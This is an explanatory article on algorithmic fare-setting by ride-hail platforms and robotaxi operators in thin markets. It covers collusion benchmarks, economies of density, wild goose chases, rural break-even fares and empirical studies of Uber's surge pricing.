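# Algorithmic pricing by ride-hail and robotaxi operators in thin markets

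## How ride fares are set and what counts as exploitation or collusion

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set and change prices without a person approving each one. Ride-hail platforms such as Uber and Lyft use it to set fares for riders they match with independent human drivers. Fleet operators such as Waymo use it to set fares for the driverless cars they control, and they also decide where the cars wait. In many places riders have only one or two such companies to choose from, so economists and competition authorities ask whether the software sets fares higher than competition would allow. A company with no rival may exploit riders who have no other good way to travel, and the software of rival companies may arrive at high prices without any agreement between the companies.

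A high fare alone does not prove exploitation or collusion. Drivers may be scarce on a wet Friday night, or a long trip out of town may cost a lot to serve.

### How a fare is made

For years Uber and Lyft priced rides much as taxis do. According to Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, both charged fixed rates per mile and per minute, with fees and surcharges on top. A rate card that Lyft published for its luxury tier lists $8.15 to start, $4.06 a mile, $0.50 a minute and a $3.20 service fee, with a minimum fare of $15.75. At those rates, a five-mile trip that takes fifteen minutes costs $39.15 before tolls or airport fees.

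On top of this, surge pricing raises fares at times and places where requests exceed available vehicles. On a platform, the higher fares lead some riders to wait or take the bus, and some drivers to head for the busy area or start work because trips there pay more.

Around 2016, both companies began moving to upfront pricing, in which the app shows a single price before the rider books. Uber says this price is based on estimated time and distance, demand patterns for that route at that time, and tolls, taxes and fees, and that it already includes any surge. Riders see the total but can no longer work out how much of it is the ordinary rate. On another page, Uber says it monitors price elasticity (how sharply requests fall when the price rises) and, in certain cities, raises or lowers a route's price based on that history. A seller that prices this way has a reason to charge more on routes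 where riders have no alternative.

Under personalised pricing, a company quotes different fares for the same trip according to what it knows about the rider. Uber denies doing this. It says that its fares take no account of personal data beyond the details of the trip, and that it uses such data only for promotions, which can only lower the price. But a company that raised everyone's starting fare and then discounted it for some riders would end up with much the same spread of prices as under personalised pricing.

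Consumer Reports tried to measure that spread in March and April 2026. Its 174 volunteers priced the same routes at nearly the same moment, and across 30 routes the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was about 50 percent. Nearly 11 percent of the advertised discounts merely brought the fare down to what other riders saw with no discount at all. Both companies put the differences down to market conditions that change from second to second. The test could not observe driver supply or small errors in riders' locations, so it is good evidence that the spread exists and much weaker evidence about its cause. (Consumer Reports does not itself claim that the companies personalise base fares.)

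### Platforms and fleets

A platform has to attract both drivers and riders. If it pays too little, drivers log off or open a rival's app, and riders wait longer. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, notes that drivers typically work for several platforms and that riders can switch easily, both of which limit how far a platform can raise fares or cut pay. Uber's *Rider price and driver fare* explains that the rider's price and the driver's pay are separate numbers. The size of the gap between them is disputed. Consumer Reports compared riders' and drivers' receipts in Portland, Oregon, and found that the companies took between 43 and 49.5 percent of each fare. Uber puts its average service fee at around 20 percent in the United States. Much of the difference is probably insurance, taxes and other outside fees, which Uber does not count as its own share.

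A robotaxi operator has no drivers to pay or attract. Waymo's *Trip pricing* lists a minimum price, distance, time, the level of demand when the rider books, and demand and availability around both the pickup and the dropoff. The dropoff presumably matters because that is where the car will next be available. The operator sends its empty cars to where it expects requests, which is called rebalancing. When it raises fares at a busy hour, no extra drivers come out, so the higher fare mostly determines which riders get the cars already on the road. A shortage is also partly the operator's own decision because it chose how many cars to put on the road, whereas a ride-hail platform can influence how many drivers work but can't order them to start or stop.

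### Thin markets

A thin market is a place or time with few riders, few vehicles or few sellers, so that one trip or one operator makes a large difference. These conditions often occur together in rural areas, but they don't have to.

A ride market can be thin in riders, vehicles or sellers. When riders are few, a car may wait an hour between trips, and each fare has to cover that hour. When vehicles are few, one booking can take the last car nearby and leave the next rider waiting twenty minutes. When sellers are few, riders cannot avoid a high fare by switching to another company. A dense downtown with one licensed robotaxi company has plenty of riders and perhaps plenty of cars, so it is thin only in sellers. A small town with both Uber and Lyft may have two sellers but only one pool of vehicles, because the same few drivers use both apps.

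### A worked example

To judge whether a price is too high, economists need a price to compare it with, and they usually find one in a small model market. Most experiments on pricing software use the version from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), where programs set prices by reinforcement learning (training software by trial and error to raise a reward, here profit).

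Two sellers each offer one service. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the share of potential riders who choose seller 1 is

q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + 1]

and seller 2's share has the same form. Here a is the quality of the service and μ measures how different the two services seem to riders; when μ is close to zero, even a tiny price gap sends nearly everyone to the cheaper seller. The 1 at the end stands for the alternative of taking neither: the bus, walking, staying at home. The usual values are a = 2, μ = 0.25 and a cost of 1 per ride, so all prices are in multiples of cost.

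The competitive benchmark is the one-shot Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, given its rivals' prices. In this model it satisfies p = 1 + μ/(1 − q). With μ = 0.25 and each seller serving a share q of about 47 percent of riders, the price is 1 + 0.25/0.53, or about 1.47. This is well above cost even without collusion, because the two services differ a little and each seller can raise its price somewhat without losing all its riders. Any price above the benchmark is supracompetitive.

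The joint monopoly price, at the other end of the range, maximises the two sellers' combined profit. Applying the same rule with the two shares added together gives about 1.92. A single owner of both services can charge more because it keeps riders who switch from one to the other.

The collusion index then gives the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

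index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If both sellers charge 1.70, each serves about 43.5 percent of riders at a margin of 0.70 and earns 0.304. The index is then (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71.

| Fare that both sellers charge | Potential riders who travel | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 94% | 0.223 | 0 |
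| 1.70 | 87% | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.92 (joint monopoly) | 73% | 0.337 | 1 |
| 2.35 | 33% | 0.223 | 0 |

The index is based on profit, which levels off near the monopoly price, so a fare only halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices already scores 0.71. The score falls again when sellers price above the monopoly level. At a fare of 2.35, two thirds of riders have given up on a ride, yet the score is the same as under competition. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, encountered this problem in markets where some language models' prices rose above the monopoly price, and so reported a price-based index alongside the profit-based one.

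The benchmarks also depend on the number of sellers. For four sellers, Lee gives 1.33 and 2.05. Errors in the benchmarks also change the score. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) reports benchmark profits of 0.183 and 0.316 for the two-seller market, which are inconsistent with μ = 0.25. With those figures, the same fare of 1.70 would score 0.91.

### Four causes of a high fare

Now take a fare of 1.80 in this market. It could arise in at least four ways.

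| Cause | What has changed | Potential riders who travel | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Each seller has cars for only 41 in 100 riders | 82% | 0.327 |
| High cost | A ride costs 1.38 to provide, not 1 | 82% | 0.172 |
| One seller's market power | The second seller has left | 69% | 0.552 |
| Coordination | Both sellers hold the fare at 1.80 with cars to spare | 82% | 0.327 |

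High cost is the easiest to identify for someone with access to the operator's accounts, because profit falls. Scarcity and coordination match in every column and differ only in whether cars sit idle while riders are priced out, which fares alone don't show. With a fleet operator, even a count of idle cars may not settle the question, since the operator could have created the scarcity by keeping cars in the depot.

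The collusion index cannot measure a single seller's market power. With no rival to undercut it, the seller's best price is both the "competitive" benchmark and the monopoly price, so the index becomes zero divided by zero. The separate term "exploitative pricing" describes a lone or dominant seller charging far above cost to riders with no good alternative. Identifying it requires comparing the seller's fares with its costs, or with fares in a similar place that has rivals.

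How far above cost such a seller can price depends heavily on riders' alternatives. Reducing the 1 in the demand formula to 0.1 roughly represents riders with no bus and no car. This raises the price from 1.47 to 1.50 when two sellers compete, but from 1.80 to 2.23 when there is only one. The lack of a rival therefore raises fares much more when riders are captive. Hall reports evidence of such riders from studies of ride-hail taxes, which find that demand is highly inelastic in neighbourhoods with poor transit and low car ownership, meaning that people there keep riding when the price goes up.

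### Explicit and tacit collusion

When two sellers both charge 1.92, each earns a profit of 0.337. If one cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, its profit rises to about 0.41 and its rival's falls to 0.20. The gain of roughly 0.07 is the seller's regret at the high price, meaning how much more it could have earned by charging a different price while its rival's price stayed fixed. Regret is zero at the competitive benchmark but positive at any higher common price in this example, so the sellers can sustain a higher price only if something stops them from undercutting each other.

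Sellers can collude explicitly, with managers meeting or exchanging messages to agree on a price. They can also collude tacitly, keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message because each expects that a cut today will bring low prices tomorrow. In the example, a seller that cuts its price gains about 0.07 once. If its rival responds by charging the competitive price permanently, the seller then loses about 0.11 in every later round. Holding the price is therefore better for any seller that values next round's profit at more than about 40 percent of this round's, the threshold in Calvano et al.'s baseline market. When software reprices every few minutes, the next round's profit is worth almost as much as this round's.

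The threat of retaliation deters a fare cut only if the rival notices the cut. Calvano and colleagues assume that every seller sees every past price, which is reasonable for goods on Amazon. Upfront fares are less visible because each quote goes to one rider for one trip, and a competitor would have to sample quotes through the app. This should make tacit collusion harder to sustain in ride-hail than in the standard model, though how much harder is an empirical question.

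Researchers disagree about whether high prices alone count as collusion. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, use "algorithmic collusion" for prices above the one-shot Nash price that learning algorithms reach without being programmed to. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion as the scheme of rewards and punishments that produces high prices. He points out that firms that lobbied for a legal price floor would also get supracompetitive prices, without colluding. Calvano and colleagues discuss earlier simulations in which programs with no memory, and so no way to punish, also kept output below the competitive level. They suspect that these programs had just failed to learn their best strategy. A firm would soon replace software that had failed in this way, but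 programs that keep prices high because cutting them would reduce profit are likely to last. Here "algorithmic collusion" means supracompetitive prices reached by pricing algorithms, whatever the mechanism.

American law treats explicit and tacit collusion very differently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal statute against price-fixing, covers agreements between competitors, and courts look for evidence that the firms communicated. A firm that only watches its rival's price and follows it does nothing unlawful. Riders pay the same 1.92 either way, so the distinction needs defending. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) sets out the two usual defences. The first is that tacit collusion is hard to prove, because two honest competitors will both raise fares when insurance costs rise, and from outside this looks just like coordination. The second is that a judge who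 found tacit collusion would have to set the price, or else order firms to stop looking at (or publishing) prices, which would do more harm than good.

Sethi argues that neither defence holds once software sets the price, because a court can have experts read the code, or run the program in a simulated market to see whether it punishes price cuts, and can then forbid that design without dictating any fare. This is a proposal, not current doctrine. Harrington concluded that collusion by autonomous software, with no human communication behind it, is lawful as courts now read the statute, and in 2025 a federal appeals court held that competitors' subscriptions to the same price-recommendation service did not by themselves establish an agreement. For rides, Sethi's argument about remedies seems stronger than the one about proof, because a court testing a fare algorithm would also have to reconstruct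 the supply of cars, hour by hour, before it could tell whether high fares came from a shortage or from collusion.

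## Economic theory of fleet pricing where riders are few

The cost of providing a ride depends on how many other people nearby are travelling. In a busy district, a car drops off one rider and finds the next a few streets away. In farming country, it may drive ten kilometres to fetch one person, whose fare has to pay for the empty trip as well.

### Economies of density

At any moment a car is carrying a rider, driving to a pickup or standing idle. It earns money only while carrying a rider, but riders benefit when more cars are idle because the nearest one is likely to be closer. If idle cars stand at random points across a flat area, with I of them per square kilometre, the straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one averages 1/(2√I) kilometres, so halving that distance takes four times as many idle cars. The average is 250 metres with four idle cars per square kilometre and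 5 kilometres with one per 100 square kilometres.

Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, use this relationship to work out how many trips a service can provide. If L cars are working, I of them are idle, the average pickup takes T minutes and the average ride takes t minutes, the number of trips per minute is

Q = (L − I) / (t + T)

The top line counts the busy cars and the bottom line is the time that each trip ties one up.

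In a fixed area, the cost per trip falls as the number of trips rises, which economists call economies of density. In a hypothetical town, rides last 15 minutes and it takes ten idle cars to keep pickups at five minutes, so each trip occupies a car for 20 minutes. With 20 cars, ten are busy and provide 30 trips an hour. With 40 cars, 30 are busy and provide 90 trips an hour. Doubling the fleet triples the trips without making anyone wait longer, because the town still needs only ten idle cars. Conversely, a town that loses riders becomes more expensive to serve per trip.

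In Castillo and colleagues' model, adding 1 percent more idle cars shortens pickup times by about 0.5 percent where cars are sparse, but by only about half as much in a city that already has many.

Each additional rider or driver shortens pickups for everyone else but isn't paid for doing so. The outcome that is best for riders, drivers and the platform together therefore requires a subsidy, with drivers receiving more than riders pay, so by that standard a fare that only just covers costs is too high. Castillo and colleagues credit this result to an earlier paper by the economist Richard Arnott.

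### Wild goose chases

A fare can also be too low. Suppose the invented town still has 40 cars, but more and more people request rides. The platform immediately sends the nearest idle car to each request, however far away it is. Pickup times follow the square-root rule.

| Idle cars (average) | Cars driving to a pickup | Cars carrying a rider | Pickup time | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
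| 10 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 5 min | 90 |
| 6 | 10 | 24 | 6.5 min | 95 |
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 16 min | 76 |
| 0.25 | 27 | 13 | 32 min | 51 |

Dispatching more idle cars adds trips at first. Past a certain point, cars spend so long reaching distant riders that total trips fall, and in the last row two thirds of the fleet is driving empty to a pickup. Castillo and colleagues call this a wild goose chase. It begins when there are roughly half as many idle cars as cars on their way to a pickup, or about a quarter as many in a dense city.

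The fare controls how many people request a ride. When it is too low, only the wait limits requests, and the wait has to become very long before enough people give up. On a platform, drivers then complete fewer trips at a lower fare, so they earn less, some log off, and the remaining cars are spread even more thinly. In this state, a price cut reduces the number of trips instead of increasing it as it normally would. Castillo and colleagues prove that a high enough fare always ends the wild goose chase.

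They also looked for chases in Uber's records for Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017, in half-hour blocks. (Knoepfle worked at Uber.) The ratio of idle cars to cars on their way to a pickup fell below one half in 11.4 percent of the blocks and below one quarter in 1.36 percent. As the ratio fell below one half, riders cancelled more often, and more of them found no car nearby when they opened the app. This fits the theory, though a shortage of cars would produce some of the same effects without any feedback. The better evidence is that, among blocks with similar numbers of drivers, completed trips fell when pickups became very long.

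Using the same data, they calculated the effect of setting the wrong fare. A fare 30 percent above the best level reduced the combined benefit to riders, drivers and platform by less than 4 percent, while a fare 30 percent below it reduced the benefit by 41 percent. An operator that is unsure of demand therefore has an innocent reason to price on the high side. If it had to charge one fare all week, the best choice would be close to the fares for the tightest hours, and higher than 92 percent of the hourly fares it would set if it could vary them. On this argument, surge pricing mostly lowers fares at quiet times, but this prediction comes from a calibrated model and needs to be tested in field studies.

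Why a market is thin affects how prone it is to wild goose chases, in which drivers travel long distances to pick up riders. In Manhattan, these chases were clearest when few drivers were working. Castillo and colleagues suggest that Uber had less data from those hours to tune its surge algorithm. A suburb with a handful of cars and a burst of requests on a Friday night could easily have the same problem.

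In a village with four requests a day, pickups are long because the car is far away, not because too many people want it, and a higher fare does not bring the car closer. The formula treats the number of idle cars as continuous, but a village with one car has either one idle car or none. If two people want that car at the same time, one of them waits, and this could happen at almost any fare. The wild goose chase is a good argument for high fares at busy moments but a poor one for constantly high fares where the car mostly sits still.

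Fleet operators have a weaker claim than platforms to the defence that surge pricing prevents wild goose chases, in which cars waste time driving to distant pickups. Driverless cars do not log off when earnings fall, so lower earnings do not shrink the fleet and make pickups even longer. An operator can also refuse distant requests, or ask riders to wait until a car becomes free nearby. Castillo and colleagues thought platforms would avoid such queues because riders would switch to a competitor's app, but riders cannot do that where there is only one operator. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, the version of the paper that Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl published in 2025, finds that some changes to matching prevent chases, although surge pricing performs better. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) proposes a dispatch rule with two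 matching radii as a remedy. In its model, the same market can settle into either an efficient state or a wild goose chase, so poor service does not necessarily mean that the fare is wrong.

### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are invented. A driverless car costs its operator $100 a day to own, insure, clean and store, plus $0.30 per kilometre driven. Every ride is 10 km long.

| | City | Rural area |
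|---|---|---|
| Trips per day | 25 | 4 |
| Empty km per trip | 4 | 12 |
| Running cost per trip | $4.20 | $6.60 |
| Share of the $100 per trip | $4.00 | $25.00 |
| Break-even fare | $8.20 | $31.60 |

The rural rider pays almost four times as much for the same 10 km, and the operator makes no profit in either place. Longer empty drives account for only $2.40 of the difference. The other $21 comes from splitting the cost of the car among four riders instead of 25.

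Now suppose that the rural operator has no rival and sets whatever fare earns the most. If it raises the fare by 1 percent, it collects 1 percent more from the riders who stay and loses its margin on those who leave. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage of trips lost for each 1 percent rise in the fare. The gain and the loss balance at

price = marginal cost / (1 − 1/ε)

Marginal cost is the cost of one more trip, here $6.60. The $100 is not in the formula because the operator pays it whatever the fare. It affects only whether the operator serves the market.

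With an elasticity of 2, the formula gives $13.20 as the most profitable fare. If riders take four trips a day at that fare, the operator earns $6.60 on each, or $26.40 in all, which does not cover the car's $100 cost. Even a monopolist free to charge any fare would therefore not serve the area.

With an elasticity of 1.2, perhaps because the riders have no bus and no car, the fare is $39.60. If riders still take four trips a day at that price, the operator earns $33 on each, or $132 a day, and keeps $32 after paying for the car. These riders are less sensitive to price than those in the previous case, and they also value rides more, since they take as many trips at three times the fare. Two operators with one car each would need $200 a day between them to pay for the cars, but no fare can earn more than $132 from these riders. If a second operator entered, at least one of the two would lose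 money until it left. The area can support only one operator, so the lack of a rival is not evidence that anyone has kept rivals out.

Of the $39.60 fare, $6.60 covers the cost of the additional trip, $25 goes towards the car and $8 is profit. An outsider sees only the total, which looks exploitative because it is nearly five times the city's break-even fare and six times the cost of an additional trip. A high rural fare is therefore not evidence of excessive profit unless one also knows how many trips the car makes, how far it drives empty and what it costs to keep.

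The answer is less favorable to the operator than the $8 suggests, because the $31.60 break-even fare assumes four trips a day, and the number of trips depends on the fare. If the elasticity stayed at 1.2 all the way down, a fare of about $13.50 would attract nearly 15 trips a day and still cover the cost of the car. Riders would pay a third as much and travel more than three times as often, and the operator would make almost no profit. Demand may not grow that much, since a village has a limited number of people who want to travel. The operator's accounts cover only the fares it has charged, so the lowest fare that could sustain the service remains unknown until someone tries lower ones.

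The monopoly fare is also extremely sensitive to the elasticity when the elasticity is close to 1. Lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 raises the fare from $39.60 to $72.60. Castillo and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in their Manhattan model. When they used elasticities estimated from riders' reactions to surges lasting a few minutes, the fare that maximised revenue was 130 percent above the one that was best for everyone together. When they doubled the elasticities, which they considered more realistic for predictable fares, the two fares were close. Whether an operator maximising revenue will choose roughly the right fare therefore depends on riders having other ways to travel, which many rural riders do not.

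### When driverless cars enter

Removing the driver's pay should make rides cheaper and might make some unserved places worth serving. Several theoretical papers give reasons to doubt that riders will get the savings, though these papers mostly concern cities. Hall points out that most ride-hailing theory assumes a monopoly platform, so how policy should vary with the number of competitors remains an open question.

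Noh, Tunca and Xu model competition between a platform and a fleet operator in *Evolution of Ride Services* (forthcoming in *Management Science*). In larger markets, the platform often has more riders, higher profits, shorter delays and higher prices than the fleet, even when its costs are higher. When the fleet enters a market that a platform dominates, the total number of cars may fall and riders' waiting costs may rise. If riders are impatient and the fleet is expensive to run, its entry can leave society worse off.

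Tunca explains in Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) that competition between a robotaxi fleet and a ride-hail platform lowers fares but makes everyone wait longer. The fleet sets low fares to win riders, the platform matches them, and the low fares draw people away from other ways of travelling. In this account, the platform can respond by changing the share of each fare that it passes on to drivers, which brings more of them out or sends some home. The fleet operator has already paid for its cars and cannot easily cut its losses.

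This result probably does not hold in a rural market, at least not in the same form. It depends on there being many people who would switch from the bus if fares fell, and a pool of drivers large enough to expand and contract. It also assumes a market that can support two firms, which the hypothetical rural area cannot. One part of the result might apply more strongly there, though. Suppose a small town relies on five part-time drivers and a driverless fleet takes the profitable airport trips. If three of the drivers quit, the other two may be unable to cover the area, and the town could end up with fewer cars than before. Noh and colleagues do not model this case, and they limit their main finding to "larger markets", which is a reason not to assume the same would happen in a small town.

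Lian and van Ryzin (2025), in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing*, model a market with economies of density, in which dispatch becomes more efficient with scale. A fixed number of driverless cars and a flexible pool of human drivers serve uncertain demand. They compare four arrangements, in which driverless cars and human drivers either share a dispatch platform or use separate ones, and either one supplier or several competing suppliers own the driverless cars. Even with cheaper cars, fares end up higher than with human drivers alone if the platforms are separate, one company owns all the driverless cars and drivers respond strongly to pay. Competing suppliers always charge less than a monopoly supplier, but only a shared platform guarantees fares below the human-driver level.

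The likely reason is that two separate pools of cars each have longer pickups than one combined pool would. A monopoly fleet then competes against a human-driven service that its own entry has made smaller and more expensive. Of the results on entry, this one seems the most relevant to thin markets, because splitting the cars does the most harm when there are few of them. The result depends on drivers responding strongly to pay, which is less certain in those markets. A rural driver with no other work may keep driving for lower pay, which would limit the rise in fares.

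Other models are more favourable to riders. In a game-theory model by Siddiq and Taylor, described in UCLA Anderson Review, driverless cars can reduce companies' profits by intensifying price competition. This benefits riders but requires at least two companies in the market. *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* (2025) reports that a moderate share of driverless cars in a ride-hailing fleet raises profits, eases congestion and lowers riders' travel costs, but that too large a share brings congestion back. Its modelled waiting times depend on traffic, so these results have little bearing on empty country roads.

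### Which places a fleet serves

*Regulating Transportation Network Companies with a Mixture of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) models a company that runs both human-driven and autonomous cars. To maximise profit, the company jointly chooses its fleet size, drivers' pay, the fare in each zone and the movement of empty cars. In such a model, the company can choose to give a quiet zone poor service for the same reason it would charge a high fare, which is to increase profit.

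Castro, Gao and Martin simulated what happens to quiet zones as a platform replaces its drivers with driverless cars. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber’s Conundrum*, they used 1.1 million New York trips taken between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on workdays in January 2020. The simulator sends the nearest car to each request, and human drivers leave when they earn too little. With 13,000 human drivers and no driverless cars, 93 percent of people who requested a ride got one. As driverless cars arrived, the platform gave them priority because it had already paid for them, and drivers quit. In the end, the platform had 9,000 driverless cars and no drivers, and it served 84 percent of requests.

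Service dropped by about 5 percent in Times Square and by 13 percent in Stapleton, a neighbourhood on Staten Island. Average waits rose by about a minute in Times Square and by 20 minutes in some suburbs. Since the simulated riders cancel after 20 minutes, those suburbs more or less lost service.

The final fleet has 4,000 fewer cars than the original workforce, which explains much of the fall. The fleet is likely smaller because a platform pays little or nothing for a human driver who is waiting, but pays for every driverless car it owns, busy or not. The first cars it would decline to buy are those that would mostly wait, as cars in quiet places do. The same reasoning should apply outside New York, probably more strongly, but the percentages come from one dense city at midday and don't show how large the effect would be in the countryside. A rural area that has no drivers to begin with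 cannot lose any this way.

Li and Zardini (2026), in *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, model which roads an operator would open to its cars. The operator has a fixed budget for equipping roads for driverless operation and a fixed number of vehicle-hours, and it picks the roads and trips that bring in the most profit. It can leave any rider unserved without penalty. They solved the problem for Manhattan using taxi records from May 2024, with about 200,000 trips a day, and set the road budget at $600,000 and the fleet's time at 16,000 vehicle-hours.

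The best network was sparse even there, leaving out many local streets. It also changed little from day to day. More than 90 percent of the roads that appeared in any of the 31 daily solutions appeared in over 25 of them. A larger road budget added little profit when vehicle-hours were scarce, and more vehicle-hours added little when the road budget was small.

Demand in this model is fixed, and Li and Zardini leave out waiting times and empty driving because they aim to plan a network, not run it hour by hour. Both omissions matter much more where riders are few. In the invented rural area, 12 of the 22 km driven for each trip are empty, so the model would put the running cost at $3 when it is really $6.60. Even with their costs understated, rural roads would struggle to be included in the network, because a road that carries four trips a day competes for the same budget as one that carries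 thousands. The stability would probably not hold, since four trips on one day may have little in common with four trips on the next. But the prediction that a profit-seeking operator leaves out quiet roads still seems safe.

A different ownership arrangement could change the outcome. Wang, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Sharing economy in the era of full automation*, model privately owned driverless cars that households rent to a platform when they do not need them. In their Chicago case study, empty cars gather in busy areas, yet some outlying areas keep good service because fewer travellers there compete for each car. This result is more hopeful than that of Castro and colleagues' simulation, partly because of the model's assumptions. Wang and colleagues take demand and fares as given and charge the platform a penalty for every trip it fails to serve, so it has a direct reason to serve anyone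 whose penalty exceeds the cost of the ride.

Renting privately owned cars is attractive in a rural area because somebody has already bought them. If the operator in the invented example could rent a car for $30 a day instead of spending $100 a day to keep its own, the break-even fare at four trips would fall from $31.60 to $14.10. According to Wang and colleagues, renting pays off when owners are finished with their cars at the times other people want rides, and the cars do not have far to travel to reach those riders. Both conditions are hard to meet in a place with few households, long distances and everyone driving to work at the same hour.

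## Evidence on surge pricing at Uber and Lyft

In theory, surge pricing keeps cars near riders at busy times and lets a platform charge less during the rest of the week. A platform also has an incentive to charge more wherever riders lack alternatives. Economists and auditors have looked for evidence of both in Uber's internal records, in quotes they collected from the apps, and in drivers' own receipts. The internal records are the most informative because they include people who opened the app, saw the price and did not book, but Uber chooses which researchers may use them.

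### Studies that used Uber's records

To learn how riders respond to price, a researcher needs prices that vary for reasons unrelated to demand. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, found this variation in Uber's rounding. In 2015, the surge algorithm calculated a multiplier to many decimal places, but the app showed riders only one. A rider at 1.249 saw 1.2 and a rider at 1.251 saw 1.3, although conditions around them were practically identical. If the second rider booked less often, the price was the likely reason. (Waiting times also changed a little at these thresholds, and Cohen and colleagues adjusted for that.)

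They applied this method to nearly 50 million sessions from the first 24 weeks of 2015 in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco. Most of their elasticities fell between 0.4 and 0.6, so a 10 percent higher fare reduced bookings by only 4 to 6 percent. They used the whole demand curve to estimate that riders received about $1.60 of benefit beyond the fare for each dollar they spent, or $2.9 billion in the four cities in 2015.

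With an elasticity below 1, a seller that raises its price takes in more money from fewer trips. Uber could therefore have earned more on a given evening in 2015 by raising its prices further, but it didn't. One explanation is that riders react slowly. Someone who accepts a surge price tonight because home is far away may use the app less next month. Cohen and colleagues stress that the price changes they studied lasted only minutes and that riders' other options stayed the same. Their estimates are therefore better suited to predicting what riders would lose if Uber broke down for a day than to predicting the effects of a permanent fare rise.

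*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) uses data on about half a million trips in Houston from March and April 2017. The city had only one platform at the time, because Lyft had left in November 2014 and did not return until May 2017. Castillo estimated how riders and drivers respond to prices and waiting times, then simulated the same market with uniform pricing, under which a fare depends only on distance and time.

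Compared with uniform pricing, surge pricing raised the combined benefit to riders, drivers and Uber by 2.15 percent of gross revenue. Riders gained 3.57 percent of gross revenue, while drivers lost 0.98 percent and Uber's current profits fell by 0.50 percent. Riders at every income level gained. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

The explanation in Castillo's 2020 draft is that surge pricing saves time for riders and drivers, but riders value the time much more. It also gives scarce cars to the people willing to pay most for them. And it lets Uber set a lower average fare, because a single fare has to be high enough all week to prevent wild goose chases. In the data, cars were idle 33.5 percent of the time and driving to a pickup 20.6 percent, or about 1.6 idle cars for each one on its way to a pickup. That is well above the ratio of one half at which wild goose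 chases begin in theory, though an average can hide some bad hours.

This supports the prediction that surge pricing lowers the average fare, but only indirectly, because nobody observed Houston under uniform pricing. The result depends on what Uber would have charged, and the draft assumes it would have picked the uniform fare that was best for riders, which a company seeking short-term profit would not do. The estimated effects also changed a lot between versions (the draft put riders' gain at 5.25 percent and Uber's loss at 1.77 percent), so their direction seems more reliable than their size.

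The draft also reports that Uber's fares in Houston were well below the level that would have maximised its short-run profit, which is some evidence that a lone platform won't necessarily exploit its riders, at least while it is trying to grow. Uber may have valued satisfied riders more than immediate profit, but it may judge differently now. According to Consumer Reports, profits from Uber's ride business rose from almost $2.1 billion in 2019 to nearly $7.9 billion in 2025. Entrepreneur's *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (2026) reports that the average fare on the two apps rose from $21.58 to $23.66 during 2025.

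Uber's most cited evidence for surge pricing compares two nights in New York. Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, in *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, looked at a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden in March 2015 and at a breakdown of the surge algorithm on New Year's Eve a few months earlier. (Hall and Kendrick worked at Uber, and this Jonathan Hall is not the economist who wrote the 2026 review of ride-hailing.)

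Hall and colleagues report that four times as many people as usual opened the Uber app after a concert in New York. The surge multiplier moved between 1 and 1.8, up to twice as many drivers as usual were in the area, and the average wait was 2.6 minutes. On New Year's Eve, the surge algorithm failed across the city for 26 minutes, and the multiplier dropped from 2.7 to 1. They report that waits rose to 8 minutes and a quarter of requests went unfilled.

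The surge pricing breakdown is a better natural experiment than the concert because it happened at random while demand was high. However, some riders who rushed to book may have been waiting for the surge to end, which would exaggerate the effect of having no surge pricing. The same fault stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were working, so the study can't show that drivers left. The study also acknowledges that drivers may have gone to the concert area because they knew when the concert would end.

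A longer study suggests that drivers' gains from higher fares don't last. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, followed cities where Uber raised its ordinary fares. Drivers earned more per hour at first, so they worked more hours, and within about two months their hourly earnings had returned to roughly the old level. Riders waited less but were probably worse off overall. In a thin market, a higher fare could therefore end up paying for idle cars, though that might be worthwhile if riders would otherwise have no car at all.

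Two of these three authors worked at Uber, yet the conclusion is unfavourable to the company. Castillo also used Uber's data and found losses for drivers. Access to the data has therefore not guaranteed favourable results, but it does affect which questions researchers can ask. Cohen and colleagues chose their sample together with Uber so that it would not reveal sensitive business information. The public files for Castillo's article replace some of the restricted records with synthetic ones, so outsiders can run the code but cannot fully reproduce the results.

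### What outsiders could measure

Chen, Mislove and Wilson collected the data for *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* without the company's help. They created 43 accounts and placed them at fixed points in Manhattan and San Francisco for four weeks. A script contacted Uber's servers every five seconds, as an ordinary app would, and recorded the nearby cars. They had first tested the method on public records of New York taxis to check that it would capture most of the cars in a fleet (KPBS, 2015).

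Surge prices reduced demand but attracted extra drivers only some of the time. According to ProPublica's *Uber's Surge Pricing May Not Lead to a Surge in Drivers*, many drivers left surge areas because they expected fewer requests there. Uber's prices also changed at apparently hand-drawn boundaries within each city, so two riders on opposite sides of a boundary could pay different fares for similar trips. By 2017, Houston had much smaller zones, hexagons about 400 metres across.

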